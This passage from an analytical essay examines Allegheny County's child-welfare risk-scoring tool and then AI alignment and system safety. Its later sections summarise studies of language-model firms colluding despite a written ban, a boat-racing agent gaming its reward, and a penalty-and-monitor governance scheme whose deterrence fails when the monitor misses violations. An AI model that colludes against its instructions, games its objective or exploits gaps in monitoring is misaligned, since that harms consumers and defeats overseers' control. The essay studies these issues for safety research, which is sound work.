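Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool brought more White children at high risk of removal to investigators' attention. Removal may have protected those children if they were in danger, as the Michigan research on equal danger and unequal placement would suggest. Otherwise, the county narrowed a racial gap by separating more families.

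### Missed children and needless visits

To find out whether decisions improved as well as becoming more equal, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted errors before and after the launch.

| Share of all neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no foster care within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
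| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure improved. For each 1,000 reports, about three fewer were closed and then followed by foster care, in both groups.

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because both define errors by whether a child was removed. An investigated report can never count as a missed child, so a county could bring the first row to zero by investigating every report. The improvement in that row came from high-scoring reports, which the county began investigating more often. Similarly, when a court removes a child needlessly, the error count in the second row falls by one.

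The third row is more persuasive. Investigators decide whether to substantiate an allegation without seeing the score, and unsubstantiated investigations became less common in every score band. Among abuse reports, the unsubstantiated share rose by about 9 to 11 points over the same period, so a general shift towards substantiating more allegations does not explain the fall. But that rise also suggests that something apart from the tool was changing in those years.

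The one outcome that worsened was the number of investigations that did not lead to foster care, which rose at scores of 18 to 20. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the harm from these additional investigations is unlikely to outweigh the gains, partly because they see no reason why a visit should hurt a high-risk child more than a low-risk one. But the rise in jailed parents that they found in 2025 may be such a reason, since families with high scores often already have a history with the courts.

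### The county's outside evaluations

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), two Stanford researchers who had no part in building the tool, evaluated V1 for the county in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They studied about 31,000 children from before the launch and 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or somebody reported the child again within two months.

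By that measure, accuracy rose and then lost part of the gain. The gain lasted for White children, but for Black children it shrank until there was no significant improvement overall. Decisions to close a report became slightly less accurate, mainly for children aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for that age group, so the tool may not be responsible. Among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, the evaluators found no significant gain in consistency. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners. This is a different kind of consistency, so both results can be true.

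The county investigated about the same share of reports after the launch as before, but the same evaluation shows that this share had been falling until the tool arrived. The decline then largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children and for those aged seven and over. Families faced no more investigations than in 2015, though they may have faced more than they would have if the decline had continued. Nobody can verify how long it would have lasted, but this is the best available evidence that the tool exposed more families to investigation.

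At full implementation, the age rule for home visits changed, and screeners began making formal recommendations, where before they had mainly gathered information for supervisors. The evaluators' list shows that the tool was introduced along with other changes, although Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening. Their estimates of the racial gap remain valid if the other changes affected Black and White families alike, but estimates of accuracy could still reflect those changes.

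Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, repeated the analysis for reports made after October 2019, a period that overlapped with the pandemic. Removals within 180 days of an investigated neglect report fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 33 percent. The tool probably did not cause most of that decline, because removals also fell by 33 percent for abuse reports, where the score plays no part in the decision.

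Their results for closed reports are more encouraging. The chance that a closed report was followed within 180 days by another serious enough for the county to provide services fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41 percent. The same measure did not change significantly for investigated abuse reports. But abuse reports are never closed at screening, so closed neglect reports have no real control group, and the comparison spans more than three years, including a period when schools were shut. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude only that the tool and the policies around it brought modest improvements.

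### How the score can widen a gap that the tool narrows

Cheng and colleagues found that decisions based on the score alone would have produced a racial gap more than twice as wide as the gap in decisions by staff who had the score. No family ever faced decisions made by the score alone. This finding is compatible with the 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which compared staff who had the score with staff who did not.

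A hypothetical county shows how both can be right. It receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about White children, and 30 and 20 of these have very high scores. Before the tool, staff investigate 24 of the 30 and 12 of the 20. With the tool, investigation becomes the default for very high scores, and staff investigate 90 percent of them in each group, or 27 and 18 reports. Staff investigate 28 of the remaining reports in each group both before and after the change. Under a score-only rule, the county would instead investigate the reports with the top half of all scores, including 60 about Black children and 40 about White children.

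| Invented example | Black children's reports investigated | White children's reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without a score | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Staff with the score and a default | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| Score alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The default narrows the gap because it removes a difference in how staff treat equally high scores. The score-only rule widens the gap because Black children have higher scores on average, and the rule carries that whole difference into investigations. A narrower gap need not mean fewer visits to Black families, who receive three more in this example.

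Neither comparison settles whether equal scores mean equal danger.

### Costs that the studies leave out

All of these studies count events that an agency or a hospital records. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that investigations can cause stress and distrust of institutions, but they measure only injuries, preventive care and jail. Nobody has measured how long parents stay afraid after an investigator leaves, how children understand the visit, or what happens when neighbours and teachers find out. The 2026 paper states that its authors do not know the costs and benefits of an investigation.

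Avoidance of services is even harder to detect. A mother who learns that the county's mental health records feed into a score might put off treatment, even if nobody reports her. A randomised trial within one county would miss this, because families whose scores are shown and families whose scores are hidden live in the same place and hear the same news. The increase in preventive care after default investigations suggests that those families did not stop seeing doctors, at least for two months, but it is not evidence about families who avoid county services to stay out of the data.

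There is no agreed test for a wrongful investigation. An unsubstantiated allegation may be false, or true but hard to prove, so researchers who count visits and removals can't tell how many were unjust.

Researchers could measure some of this by surveying families just above and just below the cut-off for a default investigation about their stress, their trust in doctors and schools, and any care they had delayed. The survey would have to look like an ordinary health survey, because many families never learn that someone reported them if the county closes the report. Researchers could also look for wider avoidance by comparing how much parents and childless adults used county treatment services before and after news of the tool spread, with neighbouring counties as a check.

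### Which harms the evidence supports

The best-supported harm is the jailing of parents after default investigations. People will disagree about whether jailing a parent who committed a crime is a harm, but it can leave a family without its income and a child without a parent. The same investigations were also associated with fewer injuries to children, so the evidence does not show that the default is harmful on balance.

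More high-scoring families also went through an investigation that did not end in foster care. The increase is reasonably clear, but whether it left those families worse off is not. Several other harms are plausible and unproven:

- The county may have investigated more families than it would have if the earlier decline had continued.
- Courts may have removed some White children who would have been safe at home.
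- Parents may avoid treatment because they fear the record it leaves.

Placements increased in the Northampton County trial. This makes it more credible that a score can lead to removals, but it does not show that the removals were mistaken.

The evidence counts against two stronger accusations. The first is that Allegheny's tool, as staff used it, widened racial gaps in screening and removal compared with decisions staff made without it. The estimates indicate that the gaps narrowed, although two of the three authors built the tool and the improvement in screening partly faded. The second is that giving workers a score makes children less safe overall. The Colorado trial makes a large increase in serious harm unlikely, at least for tools used as they were in the trial. Both results concern tools from one group of developers and can't be applied to commercial products like the one Illinois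 dropped.

None of the studies compares the Allegheny tool with a different design, such as a model without juvenile probation records or score bands based on households instead of children. A tool can improve on the screening done in 2015 and still lead to investigations of families that a different design would have left alone, and no evaluation has counted those families.

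## Whether any part of the system was misaligned

An investigation opened by default can end with a parent in jail even if nothing in the screening system malfunctions. The software computes the score its documentation describes, the rule makes investigation the default, a supervisor leaves the default in place, and an investigator reports what they find in the home. Whether any of these parts was misaligned depends on what we expect that part to do.

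### Three standards

A part of a system may meet its specification (its written design or job description), achieve what its designers intended, or serve the people affected. The specification may not correctly describe what the designers intended. Suppose a builder hangs a fire door exactly as drawn. The door meets its specification, but if the drawing shows it opening the wrong way, it doesn't do what the architect intended. If it opens the right way but some people in the building are too weak to push it, the door is as the architect intended, but those people still can't get out.

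In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system can follow its instructions and still damage the interests of the people it affects.

| Part | Meets its specification? | Matches its designers' intention? | Serves reported families? |
|---|---|---|---|
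| Model (V2) | Largely | Scores track injury, but perhaps not equally across groups | Depends on how staff use it |
| High-risk protocol | Apparently | Flags high scores, including those of children the caller did not mention | Near the cut-off, fewer injured children and more jailed parents |
| Screeners and supervisors | Mostly | Mixed evidence on whether decisions became more consistent | Narrower racial gap than the score alone would produce |
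| County | Disputed | Fewer missed children on some measures | Some outcomes improved, and nobody has measured others |

V2 was moderately good at predicting removal, which was its written task. But the county's current web page describes the score as a likelihood of harm. If that were the specification, nobody could say the model met it, because the developers never trained it to predict harm.

The county is the hardest part of the system to judge by its specification. The nearest thing a public agency has to one is the law. Federal lawyers looked into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities, but the outcome is not established. A finding of discrimination would mean that the county had failed to meet its specification, however well the software ran. If a caseworker did tell the Hackneys that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, someone on the staff also broke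 the rule that keeps scores inside the screening office. So it is fairly safe to say that the V2 model and the protocol worked as specified, but less safe to say so of the staff and the county.

### The misspecified objective

Many alignment researchers would say this gives the model too much credit. The county cares about maltreatment, but the model predicts removal. Giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers care about is called misspecification, and Großmann lists it among the ways training for alignment goes wrong. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

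There is a good argument that a model that predicts removal is misaligned if the agency using it is worried about maltreatment. A program trained to play a boat-racing game for points might learn to circle in a harbour because that scores more than finishing the race. If meeting the written objective were enough for alignment, this program would be aligned, and so would every other system that exploits a badly written reward. Hardly anyone in the field would accept that. By the same reasoning, the removal model can work as specified and still be misaligned, because the fault is in the specification.

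The tool's defenders can answer that the developers hid nothing, since they published the target and its weaknesses. Allegheny's developers got the model they had described, unlike the designers of the racing program, who would be surprised by what it did.

That is a reasonable defence of their honesty, but it doesn't answer the objection, since people can knowingly choose an objective that differs from what they care about. Harm that the designers expected also wouldn't count as an accident under an influential 2016 definition, in which a system built for a designer's task produces "harmful and unexpected results". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses this definition and argues that AI systems in sensitive areas need safety requirements agreed among everyone with a stake in them, because a developer's intention is too narrow a test. The county chose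 removal as the objective openly, but the families in Allegheny had no say in that choice.

Much of the harm arguably comes from how the county combined the target with its records and rules. A prediction that a child will be removed affects a family only when someone acts on it. Colorado used a closely related model with the same target but no default response to the score, and children there had fewer hospital visits when workers could see the score.

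To test this reply, suppose the developers had found a perfect target, so that the model predicted maltreatment itself, and its errors were as often too high as too low. Suppose also that each child in two families has a 10 percent chance of maltreatment, and that the model's estimate for each child is equally likely to be 6 or 14 percent, independently of the others. By default, the county investigates any household with an estimate above 12 percent. A family with one child would face a default investigation half the time, and a family with three would face one seven times out of eight, although each child's true risk is below the threshold. The model has the right objective, and the error comes from using the highest of the three estimates.

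Other problems would remain even if the model had a perfect target. An investigation would still add records that could raise a family's next score, and a ranking by danger would still put a family that a visit cannot help above one that it can. But no change to the rules would fix the problem in the earlier two-group example, where officials removed children from one group more readily and the model gave that group higher scores as a result. Those scores would still be misleading even if the county gave them less influence.

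The objection is therefore right about the proxy, and the reply is right about the household maximum, the record loop and the cut-offs. The remaining disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. Nobody has shown that V2 was misaligned in the sense of pursuing something other than its assigned task. But by the county's own account, the task differed from what the county cared about, so the system was misaligned if the word refers to the choice of task.

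### What a bad outcome can prove

Großmann argues that a harmful outcome does not by itself establish that a system was misaligned. An aligned system can cause harm by accident or through events outside the model, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If the county closes a report with a score of 2 and the child later dies at home, many people would conclude that something was misaligned. But a score of 2 means a low chance of removal, and some children with low scores will come to serious harm even if every forecast is sound.

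He compares the problem to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on results would make that system misaligned decades after it had done what its users wanted.

An intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that someone would have approved of. Unless people specify the relevant intention before they look at the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as unintended. Allegheny is a better case than most because the county put its aims in writing, so researchers can test the tool against those aims without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

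The opposite claim, that no component was misaligned, can become just as hard to refute. This happens if someone infers each part's specification from its behaviour, so that whatever the software did counts as what it was meant to do. It also happens if someone sets aside each fault on discovery as a mere malfunction. The database fault that fed V1 false zeros was a malfunction, and there is a good reason to separate it from harm caused by the design. But if people exclude every failed part before asking whether any part failed, the answer can only be no, and "interaction" becomes a name for whatever harm is left over.

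The claim becomes testable if its supporters name a dated document for each part and state in advance what would count against them:

- For the model, removals among newly investigated children that differ clearly from its predictions, overall or within one group.
- For the protocol, a log showing households that met the rule and did not get the default.
- For the staff, overrides without written reasons, or scores passed to investigators.
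- For the county, a ruling that its inputs or its procedures broke the law.

The model test needs care because the county chooses which families to investigate, and officials' decisions could make removals match the predictions. Even so, each of these findings is possible. Nobody has publicly resolved the allegations about the last two.

### Accidents without a failed part

Engineers debated this question about machines long before child welfare risk scoring existed. The field of system safety treats accidents as a problem of how a whole system is designed and controlled. Its best-known text, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), presents methods that apply to any large system of people and technology.

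*Engineering a Safer World* describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a burst of false signals, which was normal for that equipment. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had missed the interaction between them.

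An alignment researcher might describe the same crash as the result of a misspecified objective that used a signal from the legs as a proxy for contact with the ground. Both descriptions fit, but Leveson's has the advantage of not implying which part to fix, since engineers could have changed the software, the legs or the connection between them.

Her definition of failure explains how such accidents are possible. A part fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. If the requirements specify something dangerous, a perfectly reliable part can help to cause a disaster. Conversely, an operator may prevent an accident by being unreliable in this sense, departing from a procedure that does not fit the situation. In Allegheny, a supervisor who overrides a high score for a good reason still looks inconsistent in any statistic that counts agreement with the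 score.

The same holds for organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still compromise safety, because most organisations have other goals that compete with it. In child protection, the safety goals also conflict with one another. Train doors, an example from Leveson's book, must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency. A rule that only ever made investigation more likely would be like a door designed to meet only one of those requirements.

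Engineers also distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system was built to its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it was the right system to build. The AUC and calibration figures for the Allegheny tool are verification, because they compare the model's predictions with removals. The developers partly validated V2 by comparing its high-risk label with hospital injuries.

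In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI. They argue that both kinds of check usually concern parts and their specifications, and that neither generally shows how a complex system will behave in real use. Tests for fairness, robustness or alignment measure properties of a model. Kroll and colleagues consider these tests necessary but not enough to show that a product is safe once an organisation starts using it.

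Their AI example of poor risk perception is the health program that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that the proxy concealed it. Allegheny's developers knew about the weakness in their proxy, but the county had no regular way to find out how much it mattered.

The paper's evidence is mainly case histories, including Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. These show that accidents can happen without a failed part, but not how often, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster. Plenty of organisations where staff are hurried and bad news is unwelcome may never have a disaster.

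Kroll and colleagues also recommend traceability, which links each feature of a system to the decision behind it. For Allegheny, this would mean a dated record of who set each cut-off, what they expected it to do, and what result would make them change it. This record would supply the fixed intention that Großmann's argument requires.

### A short hazard analysis of neglect screening

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a standard method in system safety for finding dangerous interactions before they cause harm. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what and what feedback they get, look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and work out what could cause them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts these steps to AI, using the criminal justice risk score COMPAS as its example.

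de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, carried out such an analysis for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and learns nothing from data, so it has no proxy target in the sense discussed here. The analysis still found ways for people to lose benefits wrongly. A citizen's record might be out of date, and a caseworker might trust the program because it "implements the law". If the citizen complained, the complaint would go to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city did not track error rates, and its own assessment dismissed errors as too marginal to count. With complaints handled one at a time, nobody might notice that many came from the same mistake. These are possible routes to harm, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone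 took them.

Neglect screening can lead to harm whether the county closes a report or investigates it. A child may suffer serious harm at home after the county closes a report. A family may go through an unnecessary investigation, which can bring fear and legal trouble, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to one of these losses if circumstances are bad. Three are enough for a short analysis:

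- A child is in danger, the county has closed the report, and nobody is due to check on the child.
- A household has a default investigation that rests on old or unrelated records, and nothing current suggests danger.
- The score means different levels of danger for different groups, and nobody is measuring the difference.

To see why a hazard lasts, we need to know what each decision-maker believes and where the belief comes from. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a basic control loop in which a controller acts on a process and uses feedback from it to form beliefs about its state. A controller with false beliefs can choose an action that would be right in a different situation. The lander's software shut down the engines because its information indicated that the craft was on the ground.

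| Who decides | What they control | What usually comes back | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners and supervisors | Whether to investigate a neglect report | Perhaps another call, which a colleague may answer | How the child fared, especially after a closed report |
| Investigators and courts | Services and removal | Conditions in the homes they visit | What would have happened to a removed child at home |
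| Developers | Target, variables and weights | Recorded removals | Maltreatment that led to no removal |
| County leaders | Cut-offs, defaults and permitted records | Counts of reports, investigations and removals, and occasional evaluations | Regular figures on injuries after closed reports, and errors that families know about |

Reported families do not appear in the first column. They know better than anyone what is wrong in their own files, but they have no control over the screening decision and cannot see the score.

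An action can be unsafe because someone takes it when it isn't needed, fails to take it when it is, or takes it with the wrong settings. Suppose a school reports that a nine-year-old has missed 12 days of lessons. The child's score is 6, but a 15-year-old brother who has been on juvenile probation scores 18. His score triggers a high-risk notice, and the screen shows neither number. A supervisor who would normally close such a report now has to write down reasons to close it, and lets the default investigation go ahead. The investigator finds that the child was ill, and the county records an investigation that substantiated nothing. County leaders have no reason to reconsider the rule unless someone compares the results of default investigations triggered by the reported child's score with those triggered by a sibling's.

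In another invented family, an only child of eight lives with a father who is addicted to painkillers. He has paid privately for treatment, so the county's records hold little about him, and the highest score is 9. A neighbour reports that the child is often alone at night. The low-risk notice makes closing the report the default, and the supervisor agrees. Two months later the child breaks a wrist while the father is unconscious. The hospital takes the fracture for an ordinary accident and doesn't call the hotline, so the agency's records show nothing after the closed report. A later accuracy test would count the low score as correct, because no court removed the child.

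Both hazards persist because the people in charge of the rule do not find out what it did. The gap is more serious in the second case, where the county has no regular signal about children's safety that does not depend on a hotline call or agency action. New reports and removals cannot fill this gap because they are most likely to be missing for the children everybody has overlooked.

A ferry disaster in Leveson's book had a similar gap. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no light to show whether they were open, and assumed they were shut. The crew member's lapse was an ordinary failure, but an indicator light would have let the captain catch it.

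An analysis like this depends on who takes part. In the Dutch study, six people from the city government, civil society groups and the office of the municipal ombudsman (a public mediator) added to a map of the system. City staff filled in the political bodies above them. Civil society staff asked what the incident reports contained and who had taken part in the risk assessments. An ombudsman researcher asked whether citizens knew which of their data the program used. No benefit applicants took part. Allegheny could avoid this weakness by inviting parents who have been investigated and people who grew up in foster care.

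### Changes that follow from the analysis

The county could link later hospital injuries to every scored report, including closed ones, and give the results to screeners and county leaders several times a year. The linking may take little technical work, since Allegheny County already publishes a homicide dashboard that combines the medical examiner's data with victims' earlier use of county services.

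Because few children are later injured, such figures could miss a real difference between groups. Suppose that, among closed reports in the same range of scores, 10 percent of children in one group and 13 percent in another were later injured. Researchers would need roughly 1,800 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the years that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, the county closed about 4,600 neglect reports a year. If each group accounted for half of these reports, a quarter of each group's reports fell in the chosen range of scores, and each report involved one child, collecting enough cases would take about three years. The county could get an answer sooner by using past reports. A difference would show that closing reports was less safe for one group, but not whether the score or the staff were responsible.

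If hospital injury records became inputs to the model, some parents might hesitate to take a hurt child to a doctor. The county would need to keep these records out of both the score and the screener's file, and use them only to check past decisions. Hospitals miss much neglect, so it would also help to interview a random sample of families, including some whose reports the county had closed.

Families also need a way to contest what is on file. The ACLU cites research in which people affected by the tool worried about its use and oversight but had no clear way to get their concerns addressed. The county could let parents see the records behind a score, correct mistakes and add missing facts, such as that a violent former partner has left the home. This process must not delay the decision on a new report, because a child might be in danger that day. Parents would therefore have to be able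 to use it at any time, with corrections applying to the next score.

A parent who is hurting a child might also contest a damaging record to get it removed, so someone outside the screening office would have to check each claim and protect the identity of the person who made the report. A 20-year-old jail booking may be accurate, in which case the parent cannot correct it and the county has to decide whether its rules should still count it. The Dutch study suggests that complaints also need to be counted by type. If 40 parents separately report that they have been mistaken for a relative, the county should repair its matching program as well as the 40 files.

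This route is valuable even if no one has predicted every way a score can go wrong. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having listed every possible cause of sinking.

The case of the nine-year-old suggests changing the notice on the screen to show every child's score, marking which child set off the default and which child the caller was worried about. The software already calculates these scores. The more familiar remedy would be to have a second supervisor review the first, but Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. A second supervisor looking at the same notice would know no more than the first. If the notice showed the separate scores, either supervisor could ask whether the brother's probation has anything to do with 12 missed days of school.

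## What the case implies for aligning models as a safety strategy

The changes that follow from the hazard analysis could affect which families get a visit and what the county learns afterwards, without changing the model's weights. Companies that build AI models put much of their safety effort into the model itself, training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests and then testing whether it does. The child welfare case is relevant to how much harm that effort can prevent, though the connection is less direct than it may seem.

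### The argument in four steps

The argument against relying on alignment alone runs as follows:

1. Safety concerns what happens to people.
2. What happens to people depends on how the components of a system act together.
3. Model-level alignment settles the behaviour of one component.
4. Model-level alignment therefore cannot guarantee safety by itself.

The first step is to choose a definition of AI safety, and no case study can settle that choice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus about what makes a research topic part of the field. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, including nefarious use and costly malfunctions. V2 would probably count as safe under that definition, because a number from 1 to 20 is hardly a harmful output and no malicious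 use or malfunction of V2 is known. A definition based on outcomes could count the harm to a family that got a needless visit because of a rule.

The case supports the second step most strongly. The low-risk rule and the use of the highest score among siblings both affect which families get a visit, and the county can change either one without altering the model. There is less evidence about how families fare afterward, and it is mixed.

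The third step is true by definition, but the conclusion also assumes that no behaviour of the model, however good, could make up for what the other components do. That holds for a logistic regression, which can only return a number. It may not hold for an AI agent that can read the whole file, question a rule or write to a supervisor, so the conclusion needs other evidence for agents of that kind.

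The Allegheny case supports only the modest conclusion that aligning models is worthwhile but can't guarantee safety. Anyone deciding how to spend a safety budget needs to know how much harm would remain if the models were aligned, and the case provides no estimate. Nobody has run the county's rules with a better model, or V2 with better rules, and compared the results.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

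People in AI policy usually call this kind of harm "structural risk", a term that goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm. A structural risk arises earlier, when a technology changes people's incentives and options, or when existing pressures shape how people build and use it.

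Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and completely, which may have helped to turn a crisis into a world war even though the trains ran as planned. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.)

A closer parallel to Allegheny is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but a more accurate one would have made no difference. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

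Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. In Allegheny, the answer depends on which person. Replacing a screener would leave the default in place, but a county official could change how the software combines siblings' scores, so that problem comes from an ordinary design decision. Fear of blame fits the structural label better, because it would affect whoever ran the agency. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the category can have vague boundaries and overlaps with accident and misuse. The label is mainly useful for prompting people to look for causes further back.

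### Whether safety can belong to a model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful link. The email may contain nothing but an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model is never given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.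 They also suspect that the belief that safety is a property of the model survives because it is convenient. If it were true, a developer would be liable only when the model's guarantees failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their essay's title. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and other failures. They also accept that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They support their argument with worked examples and a small test of their own in which language models wrote persuasive phishing emails, but they do not measure how much misuse model training has prevented.

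Allegheny's officials are not misusing the tool, so this is not the kind of case the essay mainly addresses, but it shares the problem of missing context. The model had no data showing that a father with a long record had left the home, just as the model writing the email in the phishing example has no access to the web page. A fraudster hides the context on purpose, while a county could collect much of it and add it to the model's inputs. Where nobody is hiding anything, improving the model is a more promising remedy than the phishing example suggests.

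Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its setting. He thinks the choice takes care in each case, and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. O'Keefe is arguing about where to intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking what an examiner can learn from a model in isolation. Someone can consistently believe both that no test of a model proves it safe and that retraining it is still the best available fix. In Allegheny, new rules could fix the household score, but only a different target could correct for a bias in removals. The developers would then have to look beyond the model, at what happened to children, to find out whether the new target was better.

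Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, draws on Leveson to argue that the International AI Safety Report confuses safety with the reliability of a component. An accurate face recognition system will reliably single out the people a malicious owner wants to persecute. Conversely, weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe acknowledges that the report's chapter on managing risk recommends system safety methods, but complains that the executive summary omits the recommendation.

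Dobbe's brief makes a conceptual argument and presents no new data. The Allegheny case is a better example than his first, which depends on a malicious user. It also offers some support for his second, since staff sent investigators to many families whose scores were too low because of a database fault.

The case is harder to reconcile with Dobbe's practical suggestion that, for many safety-critical uses, building simpler models would be wiser than adopting general-purpose AI. V2 is about as simple as a useful predictive model gets, but its scores still interacted badly with the household rule. Auditors can find such interactions more easily when the model is simple, but they still have to look for them.

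### When several aligned agents work together

The arguments so far concern a single model working among people and rules. Großmann makes the broader claim that alignment does not generally compose: AI systems that are each aligned can behave badly as a group, and an aligned group can still do harm once it interacts with human institutions. Alignment would then need to be addressed again at every level, from the single model to the organisation.

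He cites several experiments from 2026. Shen and colleagues built single agents and multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents spoke could substantially alter the group's decision, even with identical models and instructions.

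Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The groups may therefore have behaved badly because interaction magnified small faults in their members, in which case better training of individual models would help. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time misses something, but weaker evidence that perfectly aligned agents would fail together. The Allegheny case can't show whether they would, because it has only one model, which interacts only with people, rules and databases.

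*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for what to do about such groups. It proposes designing institutions to govern the agents, much as a state uses laws and fines to influence firms whose motives it cannot inspect. A published, machine-readable set of rules, called a governance graph, would list the standings an agent can have, such as "fined" or "suspended", and what moves an agent from one to another. One program would monitor the agents' public actions for violations, and another would impose the penalties.

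The aim is to make good behaviour the best choice even for an agent with bad goals. If uᵢ(a) is what agent i gains when the agents take actions a, and Sᵢ(a) is its penalty, the agent faces a new payoff:

uᵢ′(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

A penalty deters an agent from breaking a rule only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose an agent gains 30 by breaking a rule and the penalty is 50. If the monitor detects every violation, the agent loses 20 each time. If it detects only half of them, the expected penalty falls to 25 and the agent gains 5 on average, so the scheme's effectiveness depends on how reliably the monitor detects violations.

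Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could keep prices high by dividing the market, each leaving some goods to the other. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes, using six pairings of models. With no regulation, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban to the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. With the governance graph and its penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs.

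The unregulated runs are the closest parallel in this research to the Allegheny question. Each model pursued profit as instructed, and the result would have cost customers money. Whether those models were aligned again depends on what they were meant to be aligned with, since a model aligned with the public interest would not have divided the market. A model that colludes after being told not to is violating its instructions, so the runs in which the written ban failed show a faulty component as well as a harmful interaction.

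The experiment's monitor also had good evidence to act on, because output and prices were visible in every round. In child protection, many errors never come to light, and a governance graph that penalised only the visible ones would add to the existing pressure to investigate.

### What 1,331 incidents can show

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of AI harms to children. They searched three public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. They included an incident if AI played a material part, a child was among those affected, and the report had enough detail to classify. They found 1,331 incidents, 1,143 of them from a single database maintained by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

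Two researchers then classified each incident separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. They recorded the kinds of harm and one main failure, defined as the one most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or designed the product | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 14.7% |
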